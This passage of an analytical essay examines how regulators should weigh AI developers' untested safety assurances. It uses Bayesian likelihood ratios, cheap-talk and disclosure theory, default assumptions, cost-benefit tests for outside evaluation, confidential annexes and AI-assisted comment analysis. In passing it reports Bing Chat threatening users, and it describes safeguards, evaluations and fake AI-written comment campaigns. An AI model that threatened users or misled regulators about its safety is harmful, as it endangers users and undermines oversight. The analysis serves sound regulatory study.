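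Kokotajlo told MPs that the industry's tolerance for risk was "catastrophically high" (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). He had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public, and alleged that some internal research and forecasts had been blocked from publication. Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology "dangerous".

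OpenAI's assurance to the Lords about rigorous testing could be true even if the company has published only part of what it learned. The FDA knew about the unpublished antidepressant trials because companies had to submit them all, but no regulator has a list of OpenAI's internal studies.

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit documents let it cancel the shares of departing staff who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, said he had not known about the provision, and wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI such powers and bore Altman's signature, though this doesn't prove he had read them closely. OpenAI released former staff from the agreements, but for years the terms had given people who knew about safety problems a strong financial reason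 to keep quiet.

Kokotajlo had refused to sign and had expected to lose the shares, which makes the testimony more credible. But Kokotajlo also runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of advanced AI, and so has a public position to defend. Both witnesses left OpenAI in 2024, and Adler acknowledged that its culture may have changed since. A committee could test the claim about blocked research by asking OpenAI for the titles and dates of the papers, but "catastrophically high" is a judgment and harder to check.

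The companies seem to have disagreed about the rules. Before the hearing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed possible questions, including whether developers should decide which models need independent testing. Afterwards its chair, Liam Byrne, described "disarray among the tech giants" over the rules. Byrne wants new legislation, so he may have emphasised the split, but if regulators hear four different answers, they have no single industry view to defer to.

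### Why the record is thin

Few assurances are precise enough for anyone to show that they were broken. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that an assessor who grades a company directly against its framework may find compliance hard to measure and open to interpretation. One remedy is to do as financial auditors do and turn each commitment into specific controls, which are procedures an assessor can observe. A promise to "maintain strong security" might become a rule that two named people must approve every copy of the model's weights.

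In July 2023 OpenAI made an unusually precise promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later it disbanded the team that led the work. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had turned down its requests for computing power. Even this promise didn't specify how OpenAI would spread the 20% over the four years, so the company could have given the team little in the first year and still planned to keep its word.

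Companies also control most of the evidence. In October 2026 METR, one of the outside assessors that developers now allow to work inside their offices, reported on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, writes that Anthropic broadly agreed with the conclusions and called the findings serious. But METR's published report had parts blacked out, and Anthropic declined to give the committee the full text because the missing material could help rival developers move faster. On 4 December Byrne asked for the full text again, this time in confidence. The risk of helping rivals is a good reason not to publish the passages, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from MPs who have offered to read them privately.

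The known failures come disproportionately from companies that disclosed them. OpenAI's own accounts are a main source for both the ChatGPT update and the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the problems with its test environments. An official who ranked developers by their number of documented failures would put both companies near the bottom, below a company that had the same failures but disclosed none of them.

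## How much an untested assurance should count

Officials must decide what to do with Company A's letter before they have a fuller record on AI developers. The company writes that its safeguards stop 99% of prohibited requests, and the regulator must decide how much weight, if any, to give that claim. Probability theory offers a way to set the weight, and economists have studied when an interested party's statement or silence should change someone's mind.

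### What the letter is worth

Suppose that before opening the letter, an official thinks claim (a) is as likely to be true as false. The letter should change that view only if a company with good safeguards is more likely to write it than a company with bad ones. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose that firms whose safeguards stop 99% of prohibited requests claim this 95% of the time, and that firms whose safeguards fall short make the same claim 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.80, or about 1.19. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the claim equal the odds before multiplied by this ratio. A regulator who starts out 50% confident that a firm's safeguards meet the 99% standard has odds of 1 to 1, so the claim raises the odds to 1.19 to 1, a probability of about 54%.

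Suppose an outside assessor tests the safeguards, and true claims pass the test 90% of the time while false ones pass 10% of the time. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the odds to about 10.7 to 1 and the official's belief to about 91%. A fail has a likelihood ratio of one-ninth, which lowers the official's belief to about 12%.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, whether the claim is true or false, a company that wrote the letter is as likely to pass the test as one that didn't. This can fail if the assessor borrows Company A's own list of prohibited requests, because engineers may have tuned the safeguard to that list. If false claims pass the borrowed test half the time, a pass has a ratio of only 1.8 and raises belief in the claim to 68%.

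Officials can easily make the same mistake with letters. If ten organisations repeat the 99% figure and officials count each letter as separate evidence, their belief rises from 50% to 85%. If all ten copied the figure from Company A, it should rise only to 54%.

The 95% and 80% are illustrative, and the second matters far more than the first. If only 40% of firms with bad safeguards would make the claim, the letter alone would raise belief in the claim to 70%. The best guide to the share of such firms that would make it is the track record of similar claims in other regulated industries. That share should be lower for a precise claim that the regulator will check later than for a vague one.

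Officials with different starting beliefs can still agree on how much the letter adds. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proved that one piece of evidence is more favourable than another for every starting belief exactly when the likelihood ratios favour it. Milgrom calls news "neutral" if it is equally probable whatever the truth. A sentence that every developer would write, such as Company A's line about sharing the regulator's commitment to safety, is neutral.

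The calculation also treats the claim as either true or false, but a safeguard might stop 98% of prohibited requests or only 60%. The official should first decide the rate below which the rule would change, and count the claim as false only if the safeguard falls below it.

### When talk is informative

Company A paid nothing to write its sentence, and the regulator cannot check it from the page. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who writes to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. They found that a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's will reveal only a rough range in which the truth lies, and that communication can be more precise when their interests are closer. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, repaired an error in the proof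 but confirmed the theorem.)

This example is adapted from *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes (Wolitzky, 2024). Suppose a model's safety score can be anywhere from 0 to 100, all scores are equally likely, and only the developer knows the score. The regulator wants to give each model as much freedom as its score deserves, but the developer always wants 10 points more. If the regulator believed exact scores, a developer whose model scored 20 would report 30, so the regulator cannot trust exact scores.

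But the developer can credibly say whether its score is above or below 30. A regulator who hears "below" grants 15 points of freedom, the middle of that range, and one who hears "above" grants 65. A developer with a score of 20 wants 30 points. It gets 15 too few by telling the truth and 35 too many by lying, so it tells the truth. As the developer's wishes move further from the regulator's, the range of scores that counts as "below" shrinks. Once the gap reaches 25 points, the developer cannot credibly say anything about its score.

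The developer in this example is honest because exaggeration would get it more freedom than it wants. Company A faces no such risk, since it wants the testing requirement gone whether or not its safeguards work. Wolitzky notes that when the sender always prefers the same one of two decisions, its message is uninformative in every equilibrium (a situation where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone). On that theory, the likelihood ratio of claim (a) is 1, and the official should still be at 50% after reading the letter.

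The 54% figure already allows for reluctance to lie and for legal penalties. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places most real communication between two extremes, one where lying has no downside for the speaker and one where nobody can fake the evidence.

A regulator can also learn something from cheap talk by asking about matters in which the firm has no stake. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but does not care which product sells, so the buyer can believe a statement about which is better. That statement raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. Likewise, if a rule lets developers screen either users' requests or the model's answers, and both cost the same, Company A has no reason to mislead the regulator about which works better. Wolitzky points out that this result is fragile, because even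 a slight preference for one option could determine what the speaker says.

A second firm that knows the same fact can also help. The regulator can threaten that if the two firms' accounts differ, it will impose an outcome both dislike, which discourages either from lying alone. But developers seldom know how well each other's safeguards work, and two firms in the same trade association can agree on their answer beforehand.

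### What silence means

In the invented figures, 5% of firms with good safeguards and 20% of firms with bad ones leave the claim out. If Company A had not mentioned its safeguards, the official's belief should have fallen from 50% to 20%, a much bigger change than the letter produced.

The argument is stronger for hard evidence, such as test records, which a firm can withhold but cannot easily fake. Sanford Grossman and Milgrom each showed in 1981 that such a firm may end up disclosing everything. One of Milgrom's examples is a regulated firm dealing with its regulator.

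Suppose five developers have measured what share of prohibited requests their safeguards stop, and the results are 99%, 95%, 90%, 80% and 60%. Each can publish its records or say nothing. If all five say nothing, the regulator assumes that each stops the average, about 85%, so the best three gain by publishing. The regulator then assumes 70% for the remaining two, so the developer with 80% publishes as well. Only the developer with 60% stays silent, and everybody can infer that its result is the worst. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom calls the reader's attitude "extreme skepticism", because the reader assumes that whatever the firm withholds is very unfavourable.

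Unravelling fails under several conditions, and most of them are common in AI.

The reader may not know whether the evidence exists. Milgrom's model in effect assumes that the reader can verify that a firm has reported everything it knows. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unravelling breaks down when a firm cannot prove that it has no evidence. Suppose that half of all safeguards are good and that developers publish good results and hide bad ones. If every developer has measured its safeguard, a silent developer's safeguard is certainly bad. If a fifth of developers never measured, a silent developer's safeguard has a 17% chance of being good, and if half never measured, the chance is 33%. Company A cannot say that it has no evidence for claim (a), because its 99% figure must have come from somewhere.

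Some firms avoid creating evidence of risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal guidance warning companies that opposing lawyers could use engineers' emails about design risks in court. A company that follows such advice has less evidence to withhold, and its failure to report problems reflects legal caution more than the safety of its product.

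A company may also withhold evidence because disclosing it is expensive. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces this explanation to work by Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia in the early 1980s. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) points out that the cost has to outweigh the benefit of disclosing. Publishing the prompts that defeat a safeguard would help attackers, but a confidential filing removes most of that risk.

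Milgrom also considers a reader who has time to absorb only a few of the firm's results. The firm then reports its best ones, so the reader should assume that the missing results are no better than the worst one shown. An official who receives three impressive test scores from a developer that ran twenty tests should assume that the other seventeen scores are no better than the lowest of the three.

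The way a regulator designs a rule can leave developers room to withhold information. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies readers who choose among a few actions, where a firm may gain by grouping good and mediocre cases together. If a rule offers only pass or fail, a developer needs to show only that its model passes, not how narrowly.

### Default assumptions and the burden of proof

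A default assumption is the value a regulator uses when a rule needs a number and nobody has supplied good evidence for one. Choosing the default also settles who bears the burden of proof, since anyone who wants to change it has to produce the evidence.

In US pesticide regulation, for example, the EPA usually sets a safe daily dose by starting from a dose that caused no harm in animal studies. It divides by ten because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. Since 1996 the Food Quality Protection Act has required a further factor of ten to protect infants and children, unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe. If the animals tolerated 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the limit is 0.01 milligrams per kilogram with the extra factor and 0.1 without it. A manufacturer that wants the higher limit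 has good reason to supply the data. The EPA does not need to prove that a pesticide harms children to keep the extra factor. It has reduced or removed the factor for many pesticides after reviewing the data.

An AI regulator could assume that an untested safeguard stops only the share of prohibited requests that outside testers have found for comparable models, say 70%. If Company A claims 99%, it could earn credit for that figure by proving it. An official might privately think Company A's claim is 54% likely to be true and still write the rule around the 70% default. Because the published default applies to every firm, the regulator can be sceptical without accusing anyone of lying.

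*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives the main argument for placing the burden on developers, which is that they usually have more information, resources and expertise than the regulator. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper also warns that regulators who no longer have to specify good practice may become more dependent on industry and build less expertise of their own.

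If the default is too generous, say 95%, a developer whose safeguard is only 60% effective will keep quiet and benefit from the assumption. If it is too harsh, it mainly hurts small developers that have decent safeguards but cannot afford studies. A regulator can reduce this harm by paying for some of the tests.

Courts may limit how cautious an agency's default can be. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's stricter limit on benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia, because the agency had not shown a significant risk at the existing limit. The lead opinion still allowed OSHA to use cautious assumptions if reputable scientific thought supported them. The decision interpreted the workplace safety statute, so it does not bind every regulator, but an agency that picks a default should be ready to explain the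 science behind it.

### When a test is worth its cost

After reading the letter, the official thinks there is a 46% chance that claim (a) is false. If the regulator would otherwise accept the claim, a test that catches 90% of false claims would prevent, on average, about 41% (0.46 × 0.9) of the harm a false claim would do. Testing is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than about 41% of that harm.

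An official can use the rule even when nobody can put a figure on the harm. If a test costs $5 million, the official needs to judge only whether a false claim could do more than about $12 million of damage. That is easy to judge for a safeguard against biological weapons, but it may not be for a filter that blocks rude language.

The 41% rule leaves out the harm of rejecting a true claim. The test fails 10% of true claims, and a company whose true claim fails may delay a useful product or spend money repairing something that works. Suppose accepting a false claim would do $100 million of harm and rejecting a true one would do $50 million. The regulator has three options.

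| Decision | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Accept the claim without a test | $46 million |
| Reject the claim without a test | $27 million |
| Test, and follow the result | $7 million, plus the cost of the test |

The test is worth up to about $38 million compared with accepting the claim untested, slightly less than the simple rule suggests. But a regulator with these figures should reject an untested claim rather than accept it, because rejecting it is cheaper. Compared with rejection, the test is worth only about $20 million, and its main benefit is that it keeps true claims from being rejected. Companies with good safeguards therefore have a reason to want a test when the regulator rejects untested claims by default.

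Any delay counts against testing, and Company A claims that outside testing would take six months. The official can start by accepting that figure. If testing is worthwhile even with a six-month delay, the official does not need to find out whether claim (b) is right. If it is worthwhile only with a two-month delay, the next step is to check how long testing would take.

### The dispute over evidence

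Some politicians and researchers would set a higher bar for acting on incomplete evidence. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that the risks behind any "highly committal" policy "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They have a good case, since a regulator that commits early can do damage, as the EPA did when it banned aldicarb and the substitutes failed to protect the potato crop.

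Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard can stop the evidence from appearing, because developers hold much of it and have little reason to publish what makes them look bad. When users found in February 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. Harms that are hard to measure or have not happened yet also leave less evidence than their importance would justify.

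Casper and colleagues propose separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company can sell. Process rules govern how developers go about it, as a requirement for nutrition labels does. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but not a process rule, since process rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 aims, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of these and the UK one.

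The two camps partly agree. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 article also called for model registration, evaluation and incident reporting, though they object that it gave regulators no specific role. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) went further and recommended transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

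The remaining disagreement concerns rules like the one Company A opposes. A requirement that an assessor test each model and publish a report is a process rule, but it is also a substantive rule if a failed test blocks the release. A regulator with little evidence could require tests and reports now and use the results to decide later which failures should block a release. A dangerous model could come out in the meantime, so this compromise suits moderate harms better than catastrophic ones.

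Casper and colleagues are probably too relaxed about costs. They call the burden of registration practically negligible, which is plausible, but an outside assessment costs far more than filling in a form. They answer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed to similar work. That is a good reply for those three companies, but not for a small developer that has made no such promise.

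They also report that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had industry ties that the article did not disclose. A note later added to the article says that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but does not name them. Officials should know this before relying on the group's authority, but it does not make the argument wrong.

Casper and colleagues also invite readers to guess which of three quotations comes from the AI debate. The other two come from old debates about tobacco and climate change, and all three sound alike. But people ask for more evidence both when a rule is premature and when they want to stall, so the request alone barely helps to tell these cases apart. A better sign is whether the person asking will help to produce the evidence. A developer that calls the evidence of danger too weak and also opposes outside testing is opposing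 the most obvious way to strengthen that evidence.

Companies can use safety research to argue against binding rules. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies present model evaluations as rigorous but young science, which favours voluntary commitments and makes the companies the technical authorities. It quotes Anthropic's response to SB 1047, which said that the "nascency" of evaluation science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2023 OpenAI similarly urged the US government to focus on maturing "nascent" evaluation practices. Companies can also cite protective measures as a reason to limit officials' access. Google said in a consultation on the EU's AI Act that prioritising privacy-enhancing technologies would make it difficult to provide direct access to datasets.

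Yew and Judge do not argue that these techniques fail to protect people, and a company's preference for voluntary standards does not make its test results false. Anthropic's position also fits their account only partly, because in August 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. Evaluation science is young, so a law that specified one test in detail could force developers to keep using it even if it turned out to be bad.

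But if immature evaluations are too unreliable to support a legal requirement, they are also too unreliable to support Company A's claim (c), that its own evaluations found no dangerous capability. An official can accept either argument on its own, but should give both less weight when a submission relies on both.

### Discounting the best-informed source

Developers could fairly object that this method disregards the knowledge of the people who understand AI models best. Company A's engineers know its safeguards better than anyone outside the company, so a regulator that gives their statement almost no weight may write a worse rule.

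The discount applies only to the bare assurance, not to the engineers' knowledge. If Company A sends its test methods and results, the official can weigh that evidence directly. Regulators appear to want such evidence. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. But the firm that knows the most may not share what it knows, as the thin citations in business comments on AI suggest. In another study that Tran and colleagues cite, opponents of the Food and Drug Administration's tobacco rules relied more than supporters on sources that had conflicts of interest or lacked peer review.

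The same arithmetic can make a firm's concession strong evidence. Meta conceded to NTIA that it knew of no sure way to regain control of released model weights. Suppose a developer would admit this 30% of the time if it were true and 1% if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 30, so the admission should raise an official's belief in the claim from 50% to 97%. Officials should therefore search long submissions for concessions, though an admission that also advertises the product deserves less weight.

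The objection identifies a real danger in applying the same discount to every company. If an honest developer pays to measure its safeguards properly and a careless one guesses, but both receive 54% whatever evidence they attach, the honest developer has wasted its money and may guess next time.

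## Asking for evidence and reading what comes in

Company A may have good records to support its letter, but the regulator didn't ask for them. It published a proposal and invited comments, so the company chose what to show. Officials can change that by deciding, before the next consultation opens, what to ask and what conditions an answer must meet.

### Questions with checkable answers

In October 2025 Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a federal ministry, consulted the public on a new AI strategy. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reprints the 26 questions. The ministry asked, for example, how Canada could build public trust in AI and what would make its AI companies "own the podium". Only one question, about how much computing capacity the country will need, called for a quantity, and none called for a method, a source or a date. Open questions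 are a sensible way to collect ideas for a strategy, but in a consultation on a safety rule they let a developer write several pages without making a claim that an official could check.

Regulators would do better to ask for a number, the method behind it and the date. Instead of "Are your safeguards effective?", they could ask "What share of prohibited requests did your safeguards stop, on which version of the model, on what date, and who wrote the requests?" The method matters because the test is easier when the company writes the requests itself. The date ties the figure to a product, which matters because results can go out of date quickly, as those of OpenAI's GPT-4 biology trial did within 18 months.

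US agencies can ask such questions in an ordinary notice, but they cannot require answers that way. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people the same questions. A general request for comments is exempt, as long as the agency gives full consideration to people who withhold details about themselves. An agency that needs an answer from every developer must send a formal information request, as the EPA did for its air toxics rules, and must have a statute that lets it compel replies.

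### Results that went the other way

An official who asks a company for "supporting data" will get data that support the company. A better request is for the number of evaluations the company ran and the result of each. To hide a bad result, the company would then have to give a false count, which is riskier than omitting the result.

American chemical regulation shows how much companies can hold back. Since 1976, the Toxic Substances Control Act has required chemical makers to tell the EPA about evidence that a product may pose a substantial risk. In 1991, the agency offered to cap the penalties for companies that handed over what they should already have reported, and more than a hundred companies submitted about 11,000 studies and reports. Many companies met a 15-year-old duty only when the EPA asked directly and limited the penalties. Companies usually have no such duty in an AI consultation,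 so it will bring in less evidence. It still helps to ask, because an official learns more from a blank answer to a direct question than from silence on a subject that nobody raised.

The Information Quality Act, passed in 2000, and its guidelines cover information that federal agencies publish, not information that companies submit, so a company can put a weak study in a comment without violating them. The standards apply once the agency adopts the study as its own, and for influential scientific findings they generally require enough openness for others to reproduce the analysis. A regulator therefore has good reason to ask for the underlying data, since it cannot easily meet that standard without them.

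The Act is hard to enforce in court. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a salt industry group and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted the data behind government-funded research on salt and blood pressure. The federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, held that the Act gave them no right to the information or to its correctness. A separate 1998 law lets the public request some data from federally funded research, but it does not cover studies that companies fund themselves. An outsider can therefore demand data more easily from a university than from Company A.

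### Who paid for the evidence

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes guidance for the health service, asks people who comment on its drafts to declare links with the tobacco industry. The US workplace safety agency OSHA made a broader request in 2013, when it proposed a limit on silica dust and asked anyone who submitted a study to say who had funded it and whether interested parties had reviewed it before publication. Disclosure was voluntary, but a group of Republican senators objected that the request could discourage comments. The same year, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended conflict-of-interest disclosure for research submitted to inform agency decisions.

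Disclosing a conflict of interest may do little good on its own. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. When a company declares an interest, officials should therefore take a specific step, such as requesting the raw results, because they will probably adjust too little if they merely bear the interest in mind.

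An AI regulator should ask who funded each piece of evidence, whether the funder could block publication, and whether the sender shared a draft with other commenters. An answer to the last question would have explained why Google and Microsoft sent identical wording to the drafters of the EU code.

### The confidential annex

Some evidence, like the prompts that defeat a safeguard, is dangerous to publish. A confidential annex lets a company file such material where only officials and people they approve can read it, but companies will overuse it if they don't have to justify the secrecy. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office reported that about 95% of the notices companies sent the EPA about new chemicals contained some information marked confidential. In 2016 Congress required companies to justify most confidentiality claims when they make them, and most claims now lapse after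 ten years unless the company renews them.

ACUS (2021) encourages agencies to tell commenters in advance how they will handle protected material in rulemaking dockets and, where possible, to publish a redacted version or a summary. Officials cannot put everything in a confidential annex, because an agency must by law disclose the data on which its rule depends.

One case shows what private confirmation can add. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government. They did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They also gave assurances that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer US standards,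 built to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed part of this on 3 December, when its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the US National Security Agency (NSA). In their statement two days later, the companies identified their findings as the ones in the NSA's announcement of 2 December.

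The public now had confirmation of the claim from a body with nothing to sell, which is much better than the companies' word alone. But the British centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not say whether the centre's own mathematicians had checked the work. If they relied on the American briefing, the two governments count as one source. The two companies' separate discoveries are a better sign that the weaknesses are real.

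The companies' actions are also evidence. They brought forward the switch of their own systems to the newer standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, which would be an expensive step if they did not believe their findings. The British centre kept its deadline for the highest-priority systems at the end of 2030. Outsiders cannot tell whether the dates differ because of different evidence or different circumstances.

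The companies' claim that they "promptly reported" the weaknesses is also impossible to check without the dates. Publishing the method would clearly help attackers, but publishing the dates would probably help them much less. A regulator should therefore ask for a separate reason for each item a company withholds. The public docket should also list, for each document in the annex, the claim it supports, who outside the company has examined it, and when the reason for secrecy will no longer apply.

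### A second round

Once officials publish the submissions, other people can correct them. If Company A claims that outside testing takes six months, a laboratory that does such tests in seven weeks could dispute the claim, but only if it sees the company's letter while the docket is open.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, routinely sets a second period for replies to the first comments. ACUS recommended in 2011 that other agencies use reply periods where appropriate. The support for reply periods comes more from practice than from measured results. One risk is that a company may save its best argument for the second round, when nobody can answer it. Officials can limit replies to points that others have raised and reopen the docket if important new data arrive late.

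Publishing responses also lets people check the regulator. ISED released the raw responses it received, along with the expert reports it had commissioned. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa credits this openness with allowing outside criticism without a long wait for the records.

### Paying for missing voices

A second round achieves little if nobody can afford to take part. Since the 1980s California has had utilities pay the lawyers' and experts' fees of groups that represent customers in cases before the state's utilities commission. The utilities recover the money from their customers. To be paid, a group must show that taking part would otherwise cause it significant financial hardship, and it must have made a "substantial contribution" to the decision. This rewards useful evidence, but the group has to spend the money first and may wait a long time to get it back. In 2013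 the state auditor found that the commission generally made awards in line with the law but often missed its 75-day deadline for deciding claims.

The Federal Trade Commission had a similar fund for its rulemakings from 1975. Critics accused it of paying groups that agreed with its staff, and Congress later repealed its power to make the payments. An AI regulator could avoid that charge by having a separate body choose the recipients. The money could come from a levy on large developers. A campaign group could then hire an engineer to answer Company A's technical claims. If Carpenter and colleagues are right that the content of wealthy commenters' submissions explains much of their success, this funding should help more than an invitation to comment alone.

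Inviting comments still matters for people who do not follow regulation. The Regulation Room, a Cornell University website that worked with the US Department of Transportation, explained proposed rules in plain language and had moderators ask visitors for details. Most participants had never commented on a rule before. Some gave officials useful accounts of how a rule would work in daily life, though moderation took a lot of staff time.

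### Mass and machine-written comments

According to Corcoran's *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2023), the FCC received 21.7 million comments in 2017 on its rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that about 18 million were fake. The broadband industry had paid for millions of them, and a college student had sent more than seven million opposing the industry's position. In Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public*, advocacy groups condemned the industry's effort but warned agencies against treating genuine mass comments as fraud.

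Most of those fakes were easy to spot because they repeated the same text, but AI can give every letter its own wording. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times story, describes more than 20,000 emails sent to Southern California's air regulator opposing proposed fees on gas heaters. They came through a platform that advertises AI help with writing letters. The regulator asked a small sample of the senders to confirm their messages. Of the five who replied, three knew nothing about the emails. The board rejected the proposal seven to five.

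The evidence does not fully support the headline. Five replies cannot show how many of the 20,000 emails were false, and nobody has established how the campaign used AI. Nearly 40 local governments also opposed the fees, and a federal prosecutor had threatened legal action. The regulator's check was useful but covered too few people. Officials who see a similar surge should contact several hundred senders while the consultation is open.

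In 2021 ACUS recommended that agencies use software to group identical comments, and that they let people request the removal of comments others filed in their names. The best protection against duplicate and falsely filed comments is to give no weight to the number of letters. Officials should not screen out short letters, because most of those that Tran and colleagues excluded came from individuals. *DOCKET* (2026), a study that links 42.3 million US comments to the rules they addressed, found that commenters bring specialised knowledge about a third of the time.

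### Letting AI read the comments

AI tools are good at sorting comments for and against a proposal but less reliable at identifying the reasons given. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models read 1,260 comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food stamps. The models matched human readers on support or opposition 93% to 96% of the time. But when they named each comment's main argument, one model produced an average of 137 themes and another 237, and the choice of model made more difference than the wording of the instructions. Part of that gap comes from differences in vocabulary, because the researchers compared the labels word for word.

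When Najera and colleagues gave the models a fixed list of 17 themes, the deep disagreements disappeared, but the team argues that the list only hid them. A human reader who saw all the models' labels often came up with an interpretation that no model had given. The researchers suggest using disagreement between models to decide which comments people should read first.

The UK government's AI unit built a tool called Consult that proposes themes for each question and then assigns every response to them. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested it on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Reviewers left the tool's labels unchanged for 60% of responses, and their corrections barely altered the ranking of themes. In an earlier trial, two human reviewers chose exactly the same labels 62% of the time. The comparison probably favours Consult, because the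 Scottish reviewers saw its labels before choosing their own.

Consult performed worst on points that were missing from its list of themes. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times, though some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes or a way to mark general hostility. In a consultation on AI safety, the most valuable response may describe a failure that no official had thought of, and a tool like this could easily file it under the nearest familiar theme. The UK government announced in 2025 that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response, although they would still review the themes.

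Canada has already used AI to analyze responses to a consultation about AI. ISED received about 64,600 responses from over 11,300 participants and used four models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to identify themes. Staff checked the results at several stages, and ISED reported a success rate of at least 90% in assigning responses to categories, which means up to about 6,500 could have been assigned incorrectly. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* noted that the ministry published neither its prompts nor its definition of success.

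All four companies had a commercial interest in the strategy, and a Cohere executive sat on the expert task force whose reports the models also summarised. Nothing shows that this skewed the summary, but a regulator that asks who paid for a commenter's evidence should also disclose which companies made the models it used to summarise that evidence.

The law professor Michael Geist objected to the result in *An Illusion of Consensus*, which compares the ministry's summary of the 32 expert reports with summaries from two other AI tools. The experts disagreed about how quickly and how broadly to regulate, but the ministry presented trust as a settled goal. Geist's test has its own bias because he asked his tools to look for disagreement, but anyone can check the summaries against the expert reports.

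The ministry's summary also gave almost no numbers, and said respondents "strongly emphasized" a point without giving a count. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* is a useful correction. It searched the public responses for keywords and found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and about harms in 34.6%. Keyword searches are imprecise, however, because a person who writes that AI will never improve efficiency still uses the word "efficiency". Several of the most common words, such as "industry" and "investment", also appeared in the ministry's own questions, so some people may have repeated them.

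A regulator with 200 letters should have people read them all. One with 60,000 can use two or more models from different companies to read them, publish the prompts and the counts, and have people read every comment on which the models disagree, plus a random sample of the rest. Staff should read in full every submission that makes a measured claim about safety. They should not use a model to represent people who did not write in. *DOCKET* found that model-written comments mostly repeated arguments from government and industry and rarely those from unions, advocates or individuals, even when researchers told the model to write as one of them.

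### Company A's claim (c), asked properly

Company A wrote that "our own evaluations found no dangerous capability". The regulator should have asked for that claim like this:

> If you state that a model lacks a dangerous capability, name the capability and the version of the model. List every evaluation of that capability that you ran, with its date, including any you stopped or repeated. For each evaluation, give the score, the score you had decided in advance would count as dangerous, and whether you had switched off the model's safeguards. Say who designed, ran and paid for each evaluation. Use the confidential annex for anything that would help an attacker, and describe here what you have filed there.

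An invented reply shows what the original sentence could have hidden:

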